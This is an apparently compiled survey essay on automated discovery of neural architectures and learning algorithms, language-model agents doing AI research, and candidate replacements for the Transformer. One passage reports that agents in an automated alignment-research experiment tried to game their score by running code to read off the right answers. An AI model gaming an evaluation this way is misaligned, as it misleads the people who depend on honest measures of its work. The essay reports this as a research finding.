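Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, divide an automated search into a search space, a search method and an evaluation method. The search space is the set of designs the program can consider, for example every network of up to 20 layers that uses five given kinds of layer. The search method is the rule for picking the next design to try. The evaluation method scores each design, normally by training it and measuring its accuracy on data not used in training.

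A popular method imitates evolution. In outline:

```
population = P starting designs, each with a score
repeat until the budget runs out:
    sample = T designs drawn at random from the population
    parent = the design in sample with the best score
    child  = a copy of parent with one random change
    train child and record its score
    add child to the population
    delete the oldest design in the population
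return the design with the best score so far
```

The starting designs can be random, empty or copies of something that already works. *MUFASA* (2021), a search for networks that analyse health records, starts from altered copies of the Transformer. A larger T makes the search greedier. If T equals P, every child descends from the current best design, and the search easily gets stuck. If T is 1, the scores don't affect the choice of parent. Deleting the oldest design instead of the worst prevents a design that got a lucky score from staying in the population indefinitely.

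Training the candidates takes nearly all the compute. Early searches trained every candidate in full and needed thousands of GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics chip running for a day). Later ones stopped training unpromising candidates early, or let all candidates share one set of weights, so that a new design needed almost no training of its own. According to Li and Talwalkar, such shortcuts reduce the compute needed by a factor of 10 to 1,000 but make the scores less reliable.

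### Searching for architectures

Zoph and Le (2016) started the modern work on automated search with *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*. A small network, the controller, wrote out each design as a series of choices. For each layer of an image network, it picked one of four filter heights, four filter widths and four numbers of filters (small pattern detectors), and which earlier layers to take input from. Zoph and Le then trained each design on 45,000 small photographs from the standard CIFAR-10 collection. They gave the controller a reward based on the design's accuracy on another 5,000, which made choices that led to accurate networks more likely.

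For a 15-layer network, these choices allow about 5 × 10^58 designs. The search trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time. It took two weeks, according to *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field. After further tuning of the training settings, the best network had an error rate of 3.65 per cent, compared with 3.74 per cent for the best human design of a similar kind. A newer version of that human design had already reached 3.46 per cent.

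Zoph and Le also searched for a new recurrent cell, the part of a language network that updates its running summary after each word. Their best cell beat the LSTM and lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, from 66.0 to 62.4 on a small benchmark. Every candidate had to compute the new summary from the old summary and the next word, so it read one word at a time. The search could not have found the Transformer, however long it ran, because the Transformer, which appeared the next year, does not keep a running summary.

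To make the problem smaller, the next searches looked for a building block on CIFAR-10 rather than a whole network. People then stacked copies of the block to make a larger network for ImageNet, a much bigger collection of photographs. NASNet, found this way in 2017, classified 82.7 per cent of ImageNet test images correctly, 1.2 points more than the best human design, and used 28 per cent less computation. AmoebaNet, found by an evolutionary search, reached 83.9 per cent in a larger version. According to *G-ICSO-NAS* (2026), it also surpassed the hand-designed networks of its time.

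For language, the Evolved Transformer (2019) came from a search that started with the Transformer and rearranged its parts. It matched a large Transformer's translation quality with about 38 per cent fewer parameters. The search cost up to $150,000, according to *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021). That paper's own search cost about $1,250 a run and did slightly better than the Evolved Transformer in three of four runs.

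*Primer* (2021) searched a wider space of more basic operations but also started from the Transformer. Two changes produced most of its gains. One squares the output of the ReLU, a common activation function that turns negative numbers into zero, and the other adds a small convolution (an operation that combines neighbouring words) to attention. *Primer* reported needing a quarter to a third of the usual training computation, which would be a large gain compared with other changes to the Transformer.

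### Random search does almost as well

A good architecture search method should do much better than picking designs at random from the same space. Li and Talwalkar tested this with a random search that stopped training poor candidates early. On CIFAR-10, it reached an error of 2.85 per cent, compared with 2.89 per cent for ENAS, a leading method. On the language benchmark, its perplexity was 56.4, compared with 56.3 for ENAS. Random search with shared weights did better still on language, setting a record for automated search. DARTS, another leading method, beat the simple random search, but by much less than in earlier comparisons.

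Li and Talwalkar checked 12 papers on new search methods from major conferences and found that none provided everything needed to reproduce its results exactly. Most reported only the best design, apparently from a single run, so one method may have looked better than another by chance.

Antoine Yang and colleagues (2020) tested eight search methods on five datasets, comparing each with the average of random designs from its own search space, trained in the same way. Many methods barely beat that average. In the space that DARTS uses, tricks in the final training affected the results more than the choice of architecture. The human-designed arrangement of building blocks also mattered more than the operations the search chose for them.

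These results mean that most of the credit for the networks' performance belongs to the people who designed a search space in which nearly every network was decent, and who worked out how to train the winner. But the tests covered only small benchmarks and one style of search space, and random search might do much worse in a space where good designs are rare.

### Searching for whole learning algorithms

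Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) built such a space in *AutoML-Zero*. Each candidate is a program with three functions. Setup fills the memory with starting values, Predict produces an answer for an example, and Learn gets the correct answer and changes the memory. The programs can use 65 operations from school mathematics, such as multiplying two vectors or taking a sine, but no ready-made layers or derivatives. The main searches began with empty programs.

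Good programs are extremely rare in this space. Only about one in ten million randomly sampled programs matched the standard method at linear regression, the fitting of a straight-line relationship, and Real and colleagues put the figure as low as one in 10^12 for other simple tasks. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on linear regression, and its advantage grew as tasks got harder, because it can build on programs that do only slightly better.

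In the best-known experiment, programs had to reproduce the outputs of small neural networks with random weights. When the search scored programs on one such network, it produced a program with that network's weights written into the code. When programs had to match 100 networks, memorising one no longer helped, and the search produced a two-layer neural network and the code to train it by backpropagation, the standard way of working out how each weight contributed to an error. However, Real and colleagues had made the search much easier by limiting it to the operations that a two-layer network uses and to programs of the right length.

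They then lifted those limits and searched for programs that tell two kinds of object apart in small photographs. The best program got 84.1 per cent right, compared with 82.2 per cent for a hand-designed two-layer network. Its improvements, such as adding noise to the input and combining weights from different stages of training, resembled known techniques. Zoph and Le's network sorted the same kind of photographs into ten classes with 96 per cent accuracy. The new search space had no practical way to express the convolutions that image networks depend on.

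Byrnes's phrase "details at most" therefore seems slightly too strong, since one search did assemble a working learning algorithm from basic operations. But the algorithm had been known for decades, and the result was about as good as a very simple neural network.

### Lion

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, searched only for an optimiser. They wrote optimisers as short programs made from 45 mathematical functions and started the evolution from AdamW, the standard choice. A random search of more than two million programs had found none that performed nearly as well as AdamW. The evolutionary search found programs better than AdamW and took about 3,000 days of computation on a single Google AI chip.

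Each test took under 20 minutes on one chip, while the training runs Chen and colleagues cared about were more than 10,000 times larger. In many searches, programs kept improving on the small tests while getting worse on a test 500 times the size. Chen and colleagues therefore retested promising programs at 10 and then 100 times the original size and kept those that still beat the baseline. They also simplified the winner by hand, removing an arcsine and a hyperbolic cosine that made no difference.

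The result, Lion, is a simple algorithm that keeps a running average of past gradients (the directions in which to change each parameter to reduce the error) and mixes in the current gradient. It then uses only the sign of the mixture, so every parameter moves by the same amount. Its closest relative is signSGD, which people had designed earlier.

Lion matched AdamW's image-recognition results with a third of the training computation, or a fifth on one measure. That is two to three years of progress at the pace Hernandez and Brown found for image recognition. With language models, Lion was 1.5 to 2 times as fast on small datasets. On the largest dataset, the models it trained predicted text no better, although they did slightly better on later tests. Jean Kaddour and colleagues (2023) trained small language models on fixed budgets of up to a day and found that Lion's advantage disappeared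 when the baseline optimiser had a well-chosen schedule for its step size. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review of optimisers for language models, asks whether an optimiser found by a search on small tasks will transfer to full-scale training. Lion's mixed results suggest that this doubt is reasonable.

### DeepMind's reinforcement-learning rule

DeepMind's DiscoRL, published in *Nature* in 2025, is the strongest result so far. Researchers normally write a reinforcement-learning rule as equations that determine how a program, called an agent, changes in response to rewards. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) replaced the equations with a neural network.

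This network starts out random. Many agents learn to play different games using the learning rule it encodes, and the search measures how well they end up playing. The search then traces how each of the network's parameters affected the agents' learning and adjusts the parameters so that future agents play better. The agents also make some predictions that have no meaning at first, and the rule determines what they come to predict. Some of these predictions came to indicate that a large reward was coming.

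DeepMind trained one version of DiscoRL, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and a later one, Disco103, on 103 games of different kinds. DiscoRL matched or beat leading human-designed rules on several benchmarks, including games not used in the search. It also worked for agents much larger than those in the search, and it improved as DeepMind added more games. These results matter because the other searches had trouble moving from small tests to large systems. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) had described a forerunner that learned its rule on toy problems and still made some progress on Atari.

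Outside tests have been less favorable, but they were also much smaller. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, trained small agents on six standard games, and Disco103 beat the ten-year-old DQN on only two. The agents made four million decisions in each game, far fewer than in DeepMind's tests, and read the Atari console's memory instead of the screen. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, found that Disco103 beat DQN on one game without episodes and lost on another. When Luo reversed the controls in a third game, Disco103 seemed to adapt better, but not once DQN had a buffer of past experience the same size as Disco103's. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, complain of a "severe lack of comparison" between methods for learning such rules, so it is hard to tell how much of DiscoRL's success comes from its particular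 method.

Gaspard also tried replacing the human-made games with 16 random neural networks that acted as games. Agents learned better with the resulting rule than with an untrained one on all 26 games tested, but they did worse than DQN on most of them. People still designed the family of random games and selected the 16.

DiscoRL is the best counterexample to Byrnes's claim, because a machine found a competitive rule for reinforcement learning. However, it remains within deep learning, because the agents are ordinary neural networks and a conventional optimiser adjusts their weights.

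### Which machine-found designs people use

Some components found by automated search are very widely used. In 2017, Google researchers used automated search to find the activation function Swish, which is now part of Meta's Llama and many other language models. Other researchers had already proposed the same function by hand. Nvidia's Nemotron-4 models and the small model nanochat use Primer's squared ReLU. EfficientNet and MobileNetV3, two popular families of image networks from 2019, combine automated search with human design. Chen and colleagues report that Google uses Lion to train the model that predicts clicks on search ads.

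In 2025, developers used architecture search mostly to fit models to particular hardware. Nvidia used it to shrink a 70-billion-parameter Llama to 49 billion parameters so it could run on a single GPU. The start-up Liquid AI used it to design LFM2, a family of small models for phones and laptops. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) says that searched architectures are now routinely competitive with human designs on benchmarks, though this is a lower bar than adoption. The main change of optimiser in large language models has been from AdamW to Muon, both designed by people. Leading companies publish little about their newest models, so the public record may miss some successes.

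### Breadth and cost

Each of these searches improved something within limits that people had set.

| Search | Free to vary | Fixed by people | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le, image networks | Layer sizes and connections | Kinds of layer, learning algorithm | 800 GPUs for two weeks |
| Evolved Transformer | Arrangement of layers | Available layers, starting design | Up to $150,000 |
| AutoML-Zero, main search | Nearly the whole program | Operations, memory, one example at a time | 10,000 processes for about five days |
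| Lion | The optimiser | Everything else about training | About 3,000 chip-days |
| Disco103 | The reinforcement-learning rule | Agents' networks, optimiser, games | 2,048 chip cores for 60 hours |

Without the limits, the search space could contain a successor to deep learning, but it would also contain vastly more programs that do nothing useful. If a fraction p of candidates is good and scoring one takes processor time t, a random search takes about t/p. AutoML-Zero could handle a p of one in 10^12 only because one processor core scored 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second, so 10,000 cores could get through 10^12 programs in 3 to 14 hours. If each test took 20 minutes, as in the search for Lion, 10,000 machines would need about 3,800 years. Evolution does better than random search, but it needs useful intermediate steps, and a radically new method may not have any.

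Each candidate also takes more work to evaluate in a wider search space. Candidates can share weights only if they are variations on one network. An unfamiliar algorithm needs its own tuning before a fair comparison, and Real and colleagues sometimes had to read an evolved program line by line to find which number acted as the learning rate. Small tests are also most reliable for candidates that resemble systems whose large-scale behaviour researchers already understand.

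Researchers have therefore mostly gained efficiency by narrowing the search space or choosing it better. Real and colleagues note that within two years, better search spaces cut the hardware needed for comparable architecture searches from hundreds of GPUs to one. *OPTScientist* (2026) describes the same trade-off for optimisers. Searching free-form code produces many invalid or fragile programs, while searching narrow spaces yields only variants of known methods. As a compromise, it uses a special programming language with strict rules about how operations fit together.

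The other option is to propose better candidates. A proposer with some understanding of why methods work would raise p without narrowing the space. This is the hope behind systems that use a language model to write the programs. Quoc Le, who worked on Zoph and Le's search, AutoML-Zero and Lion, co-founded a company called Discovery Loop in August 2026 to automate research in machine learning and other sciences. The Indian Express' *Meet Discovery Loop, AI startup launched by Google DeepMind’s top researchers* (2026) reports that the founders think automated research could lead to architectures beyond the Transformer. But his co-founder Oriol Vinyals told the press that current models aren't "super strong" at coming up with new ideas.

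## Language-model agents as AI researchers

A language model trained on millions of programs and research papers can propose changes that a blind search would rarely find. Some researchers put such a model inside a search program that scores every proposal automatically. Others run it as an agent that writes and runs code and uses the results to choose what to try next, often for many hours.

### How AlphaEvolve works

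AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind introduced in May 2025, is the best-known search program of this kind. It resembles the evolutionary search that produced Lion, except that a language model writes the changes. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the cycle roughly as follows.

1. A person writes a description of the problem, a first program that works, and an evaluator, which is a program that scores any candidate.
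2. The system draws some earlier programs from its database and puts them into a prompt for a language model.
3. The model rewrites part of the code.
4. The system compiles and runs the result, and the evaluator scores it.
5. Correct programs with high scores go into the database, and the cycle starts again.

If only the highest scorers survived, the database would soon fill with near copies of one program. AlphaEvolve can therefore keep several populations that develop separately, as well as the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one. This gives unusual approaches time to improve before they have to compete.

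A language model can improve on random search by raising the fraction of candidates that are useful. If one proposal in a thousand helped, a search with 20-minute tests would need about two weeks on one machine to find it. But the model has to know the domain. According to *Closed-Loop LLM Discovery of Non-Standard Channel Priors in Vision Models* (2026), models that are simply prompted for a new image network can produce designs whose layers don't fit together, which wastes tests.

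People also still define the problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that mathematical experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. *EvoX* (2026) automates another part of the work by evolving the search strategy along with the solutions. Starting from random sampling, it beat three existing systems on 96 per cent of its mathematics and systems benchmarks. The evaluator remains outside the loop. It is the hardest part to write for a new learning method, because nobody has a quick test that reliably shows how a method will perform at large scale.

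### Changes to learning methods

AlphaEvolve has made existing methods run faster, for example by improving data-centre scheduling and matrix-multiplication code (*Towards Scientific Intelligence*, 2025). Searches of this kind have less often changed the methods themselves. Two searches that did so each improved a formula inside a method that people had invented. In early 2026, a DeepMind team used AlphaEvolve to rewrite counterfactual regret minimisation, which programs use to learn games with hidden information, such as poker. The new version changes how quickly it discounts early experience depending on how unstable the learning currently is, and it beat leading human-designed versions on small test games. ShinkaEvolve, a related system from the Japanese company Sakana AI, found a new training penalty that spreads work more evenly across a mixture of experts.

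Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, published a much simpler set-up in March 2026. According to Sina's *当AI研究员跑了十二周，它学会了什么，又学不会什么* (2026), a language model edits a 630-line training script, uses it to train a small language model for five minutes, and keeps the change if the result improves. Karpathy reported that over about two days an agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. All of them also worked on a model twice as deep, where they cut the time to reach GPT-2's level from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or 11 per cent.

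The gain is impressive because Karpathy had already tuned the code by hand, but it is small. At the pace Ho and colleagues measured, an 11 per cent saving equals about six weeks of progress. The changes included adding a missing scaling factor in attention and improving the optimiser settings, which are the kind of changes a careful engineer would find with more time.

Anthropic's experiment with automated alignment researchers, published in April 2026, comes closer to inventing a training method. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model learns from the imperfect answers of a weaker one. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Anthropic's human researchers spent seven days improving known methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97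 in five days, with about 800 hours of combined work that cost roughly $18,000.

The best method then scored 0.94 on new mathematics problems but only 0.47 on coding problems, and it gave no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4. Some agents also tried to game the score, for instance by running code to read off the right answers. Agents can evidently outdo people on a problem with a clear score and quick experiments. Chen and colleagues also had trouble with weak transfer in their search for Lion.

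### Agents that carry out whole projects

PostTrainBench (2026) measures whether agents can turn a raw language model into a useful one. Each agent gets a small model, a target benchmark and ten hours on one data-centre chip, and has to find its own data and training method. The raw models averaged about 7.5 per cent across the benchmarks. Although the work did not require a new method, the best agent raised this to only 23.2 per cent, while the versions trained by the models' human developers averaged 51.1. On one narrow task, calling software functions correctly, an agent got a small Google model to 89 per cent, against 67 for Google's own version. The comparison favours the developers, who had far more time and computation, and the agents have improved since.

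The AI Scientist, which Sakana AI and its academic partners described in *Nature* in March 2026, generates ideas, writes and runs experiments, and writes up the results. Its developers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' consent, and one scored high enough for acceptance. That paper reported that a training penalty meant to help networks combine concepts didn't work. Workshops accept a much larger share of papers than the main conferences do. Fujimura (2026) points out in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* that people had chosen the research area and selected which outputs to show.

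Fujimura's own system also chooses the question. All five of its final runs went from a question to a revised paper without human research input, and AI reviewers judged the papers to be at or near workshop level. But during development, the topics the agents proposed and picked changed a great deal when Fujimura reworded the short description of the research area, so a person still had a good deal of influence over the direction.

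Kirgis and colleagues used stricter judges in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, another leading conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results. Repeating one case with GPT-5.6 Sol gave much the same result. Two cases are very few, and researchers may be unusually critical of a rival answer to their own question, but they also know better than any workshop reviewer what a good answer would look like.

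The largest experiment so far ran from August to November 2026 on the preprint site alphaXiv. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes how 35 laboratories ran 936 agents, which wrote 936 studies, reviewed each other's work and founded a journal. People chose the topics and budgets but were told not to write code or edit papers. Most experiments used open models of at most 14 billion parameters. Two AI judges scored 202 of the studies and comparable human preprints without being told which were which. A Russian news report, *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), gives the average scores.

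| Criterion (out of 10) | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

AI judges may favour the thorough style in which AI systems write, which would inflate the agents' scores on the first two rows. The gap in novelty is small, but it is consistent with the organisers' observation that agents often picked familiar topics and slight variations on existing tests. In *The Agentic Scientist* (2026), David Ha of Sakana AI similarly writes that fully autonomous research agents have a "limited ideation radius" and pursue short-sighted improvements. He presents a successor to The AI Scientist that can also work alongside human researchers.

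### Judging ideas before testing them

Most research ideas fail, so an agent that could tell good ones from bad in advance would need far fewer experiments. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* by taking pairs of ideas for the same goal from published papers and asking which had performed better. Their system, a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 that could also search the literature, was right 77 per cent of the time on the full test. On a set of language-processing ideas it scored 64.4 per cent, while human experts scored 48.9 per cent, about chance. On unpublished ideas it scored 63.6 per cent. Models without the fine-tuning did no better than chance.

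An accuracy of 64 per cent on pairs would make research somewhat more efficient, but it wouldn't be enough to pick out one promising architecture among thousands. A model that learns from published results also has the least evidence about ideas that resemble nothing published.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared agents' research ideas with the papers that people went on to write, and had reviewers rate documents without knowing their source. Reviewers thought the proposals with no counterpart in the human record were the least likely to succeed. Neither newer models nor more background material brought the agents' proposals closer to what people chose to work on.

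These ratings are predictions, and the study's own examples show that they can be unreliable. One reviewer gave a real 2026 paper 25 points overall and guessed that an AI had written it, then gave 75 points to a proposal from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and guessed that a human had written it. Reviewers would probably also underrate an idea that breaks with current practice at first. The finding is therefore decent evidence that agents' unusual ideas are mostly bad, but reviewers could easily miss a rare excellent one.

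### What the companies report about themselves

The table gives AI companies' self-reported figures on how much of their own research they have automated. The Anthropic figures are as reported by Chan and colleagues, and the others come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026).

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: tasks of 2 to 4 human hours that agents complete alone | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
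| OpenAI: tasks of 4 to 8 human hours | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) |
| Anthropic: share of approved code that AI writes | Low single digits (January 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) |
| Anthropic: research work that AI completes with only high-level supervision | 1% (March 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so part of the rise may not reflect better models. Success rates also vary by task, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that agents still rarely did high-level planning in September. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents struggle with research judgment and experiment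 planning, and that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person a long time to fix.

OpenAI also asked its researchers who had the core ideas behind its recent models. Their answers, reported in Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), are more directly relevant to new paradigms than any success rate. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the researchers who worked on initial training credited every core idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, one of them credited OpenAI's coding agent Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but only worked well after Codex suggested a modification. Researchers in later-stage training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

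The same report describes some agent output as "AI slop", and one researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI judged GPT-6.2 Astra to be its first released model at the "High" level for AI self-improvement. In an internal survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career human engineer and a 2024 model. Models could be this helpful with engineering while people still supply nearly all the original ideas.

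### Whether insight can be done in parallel

Some researchers think that this division of labour has a deeper cause than the weakness of current models. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, treats a project as a series of decisions and calls a decision novel if the agent's training gives it no reliable idea of the right answer. Someone has to supply those decisions, and Liang argues that each depends on understanding what came before. The result resembles Amdahl's law, a formula from parallel computing:

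speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Here s is the share of the work that has to happen one step after another, and N is the number of workers. If s is 0.1, ten workers finish the job about 5 times as fast as one, and a million workers finish it just under 10 times as fast. Liang thinks that inventing new architectures and training paradigms is almost entirely serial, so running more copies of an AI researcher wouldn't help much, but running each copy faster would. A system that thought 100 times as fast as a person could do a year of that person's serial thinking in under four days.

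OpenAI's chips could supply an estimated 20 million researcher-days of work each day. If Liang is right, most of that work would be useless for finding a successor to deep learning, and only the speed of a single line of thought would matter.

However, the argument underrates search, because agents that make enough attempts can use an automatic test to find a correct answer. Liang accepts that agents can correct themselves when such a test exists, but says that knowing whether an answer is correct doesn't help anyone know what the correct answer is. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, 3,000 independent attempts have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one success, which the test will identify. A large population of agents can therefore shorten each step, although it can't start the tenth step before the ninth is finished. The attempts have to be independent, and the alphaXiv agents'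 preference for familiar topics suggests that copies of similar models tend to try similar things. There may also not be enough chips to test that many ideas.

Liang's model is also mainly about people directing agents. It assumes that a human sets the goals and excludes AI that pursues its own, so applying it to AI that improves itself is more of an analogy than a result. The way around the model's limits that Liang takes most seriously is an agent that learns during a task, so that the novel share of the work shrinks as it goes. Liang thinks this would need an architectural breakthrough, which makes it one of the few places in this debate where a successor to deep learning might be needed to find the next one.

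### Whether agents can leave their framework

In *The Industrialization of Research*, Jeannot (2026) worries that research led by AI might produce many incremental results while changes of framework become rarer. Language models are very good at recombining what they have read, but some discoveries required giving up existing concepts. Physicists had much of the relevant data before 1905, but Einstein still had to abandon deeply held intuitions about space and time to reach special relativity. Jeannot considers it an open question whether current systems can abandon concepts in this way.

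The usual reply is AlphaZero, which found new strategies without human examples but had fixed rules and an easy way to score each game. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* tests something closer to research. An agent received descriptions of chip-design problems from recent conference papers, with the published solutions removed. It produced a workable mechanism in 95 per cent of 165 runs, rediscovering the published solution in 32 per cent and finding a valid alternative in 64 per cent. The model may have been trained on some of these solutions, and people had already stated each problem clearly, work that the paper calls the scarce resource. The paper also gives an example of an industry missing a structural idea. Chip companies kept selling uniform designs for running language models, although reading a prompt and generating an answer put very different demands on a chip, and separate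 hardware for each could have delivered about twice the throughput.

Mathematics provides stronger examples, because a proof is either right or wrong. In February 2026, the computer scientist Donald Knuth reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved a combinatorics problem he had worked on for several weeks. It took a few hours and about thirty attempts. Knuth checked the solution and wrote the proof himself. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. It used tools from algebraic number theory that, according to Jeannot, nobody had thought to apply to the problem. OpenAI published the result with remarks by the mathematicians Tim Gowers and Noga Alon.

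The claims from November are larger, and their status is less clear. AIAIAI.FYI's *Research* (2026), a page of news summaries, cites the mathematician Gil Kalai on papers that OpenAI released on 24 November. One gives a "strongly polynomial" algorithm for linear programming, which mathematicians had sought for decades. The number of steps in such an algorithm depends on the number of variables and constraints, not on the size of the numbers. The summary doesn't mention any independent check. Mowshowitz and AIAIAI.FYI also mention a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with Claude's help, which Mowshowitz calls a claimed proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. If the Lean statement correctly expresses the hypothesis, little else could be wrong, but neither source reports that anyone has confirmed this. Byrnes had used the Riemann hypothesis as his example of a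 problem that could resist everyone for a long time, so a confirmed proof would weaken his comparison with the brain's algorithm.

Terence Tao, another leading mathematician, has called the big companies' AI proofs "toxic waste" because they don't bring understanding. That lack of understanding matters less for a takeoff than for mathematics, since a company could use a learning algorithm that nobody understood.

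Jeannot's side can still describe the Erdős result as recombination, since algebraic number theory already existed. The Transformer was a recombination in the same sense, because attention already existed and Google's researchers' new step was to rely on it alone. If the largest measured innovation in deep learning was a recombination, AI agents might find the next one without an Einstein-like leap. The mathematical results show that current systems can sometimes make a surprising combination that experts had missed. They are weaker evidence that these systems can discover learning algorithms, which are much harder to score than proofs.

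### Tests that would settle the dispute

Jeannot suggests giving an AI all the scientific data available up to 1905 and asking whether it can discover special relativity. A version for AI research would be easier to score. Researchers could train a model only on text from before June 2017, when the Transformer appeared, and give it the LSTM networks of the time, a budget for experiments and the goal of predicting text more accurately as computation grows. Gundlach and colleagues saw the Transformer's advantage even in small runs, so agents could notice it without a huge training run. If agents repeatedly found the Transformer or something equally good, it would be hard to argue that they can't leave the framework they learned.

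The people who set up such a test would know the answer and might steer the agents towards it, for example through their choice of chips or benchmark. A failure would also be hard to interpret, because a model trained only on older text might be weaker than current models.

Liang's claim needs another experiment. Researchers could give the same unsolved problems to groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents that think at the same speed, and measure how long each group takes to find a solution that passes the tests. The problems should require several discoveries in a row, because many parallel guesses might be enough for a single step. If the time keeps falling as the groups grow, insight is less serial than Liang thinks.

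The most direct evidence would be agents devising a new architecture or learning algorithm that replaced the standard one at the core and beat a well-tuned version of it at the largest scale. The research logs would have to show that no person supplied the idea, and an outside group would have to reproduce the gain. No case so far meets this description. OpenAI's question about who had the core ideas is a rough way to watch for one. Between September and November 2026, the answers moved from no contribution by Codex to a few insights and one useful modification.

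## Candidate replacements for the Transformer

So far, people rather than AI agents have designed the networks that compete with the Transformer, and these networks still learn in the usual way. Most of them aim to process long texts with less computation, because the computation attention requires grows with the square of the text's length.

### Why attention gets expensive

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard form of attention. The network turns each token into three lists of numbers, called a query (used to find relevant tokens), a key (compared with other tokens' queries) and a value (the information passed to other tokens).

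1. It multiplies the token's query by the key of every token up to t and adds up the products, which gives one score per token.
2. It divides the scores by √d, where d is the length of a key, and converts them into positive weights that add up to 1. This conversion is called a softmax.
3. It adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight.

output(t) = Σ softmax(q(t)·k(i) / √d) · v(i)

Attention requires about n²/2 comparisons for a text of n tokens. That is half a million for 1,000 tokens and 500 billion for a million tokens, so a text 1,000 times as long requires a million times as many comparisons.

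*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) estimates that an attention layer takes about n²·d operations and a recurrent layer about n·d², where n is the number of tokens in the text and d is the number of values the network keeps per token. With d at 512, attention took less computation for any text shorter than 512 tokens. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* lists a d of 7,168 and a maximum input of a million tokens for Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. By the same rough count, full attention over an input of that length would take about 140 times as much computation as a recurrent layer.

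When generating text, a Transformer stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in the KV cache and rereads them to produce each new token. Chips do arithmetic much faster than they read memory, so much of the chip sits idle.

The compute needed for attention grows with the square of the input length, and a better algorithm is unlikely to change that. *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (2022) proves that exact attention can't be computed substantially faster, assuming a standard conjecture about hard logic problems, and gives similar limits for several approximations. Candidate replacements therefore compute something different. They save the most compute when a model runs on long inputs, and less in training, because developers do much of it on passages of a few thousand tokens, where attention is a smaller share of the total.

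### Networks with a fixed-size memory

Linear attention removes the softmax, so the output for token t is the sum of (q(t)·k(i))·v(i) over the earlier tokens. The query can be taken outside this sum, so the network needs only a single table S, the running sum of the products of keys and values. The table stays the same size however long the text gets, and each new token takes the same amount of computation.

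The weakness is that the table fills up. If a story puts a key in a drawer and later moves it to a desk, plain addition blends the two locations. Gated DeltaNet, which several released models use, corrects the table instead:

1. Fade the old table by a factor α between 0 and 1, which depends on the current token.
2. Look up the value that the table already holds under the new key.
3. Subtract this from the new value to get the error.
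4. Write a share β of the error into the table.
5. Read the table with the query to produce the output.

Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, reached a similar design from control theory. Such state-space models keep a state h that they update by a rule of the form

h(t) = α(t)·h(t−1) + γ(t)·B(t)·x(t), with output C(t)·h(t)

where x is the input and the network computes the other factors from it. By choosing α, it decides how quickly to forget.

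*Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version, and Gu and Dao are also senior authors. One change lets the state rotate as well as fade. If the state makes a half turn at each 1 in a list, its final position shows whether the number of 1s is odd or even. Mamba-3 scored 100 per cent on this task, while Mamba-2 did no better than guessing. Another change makes the chip do more arithmetic each time it reads the state from memory, using capacity that would otherwise sit idle.

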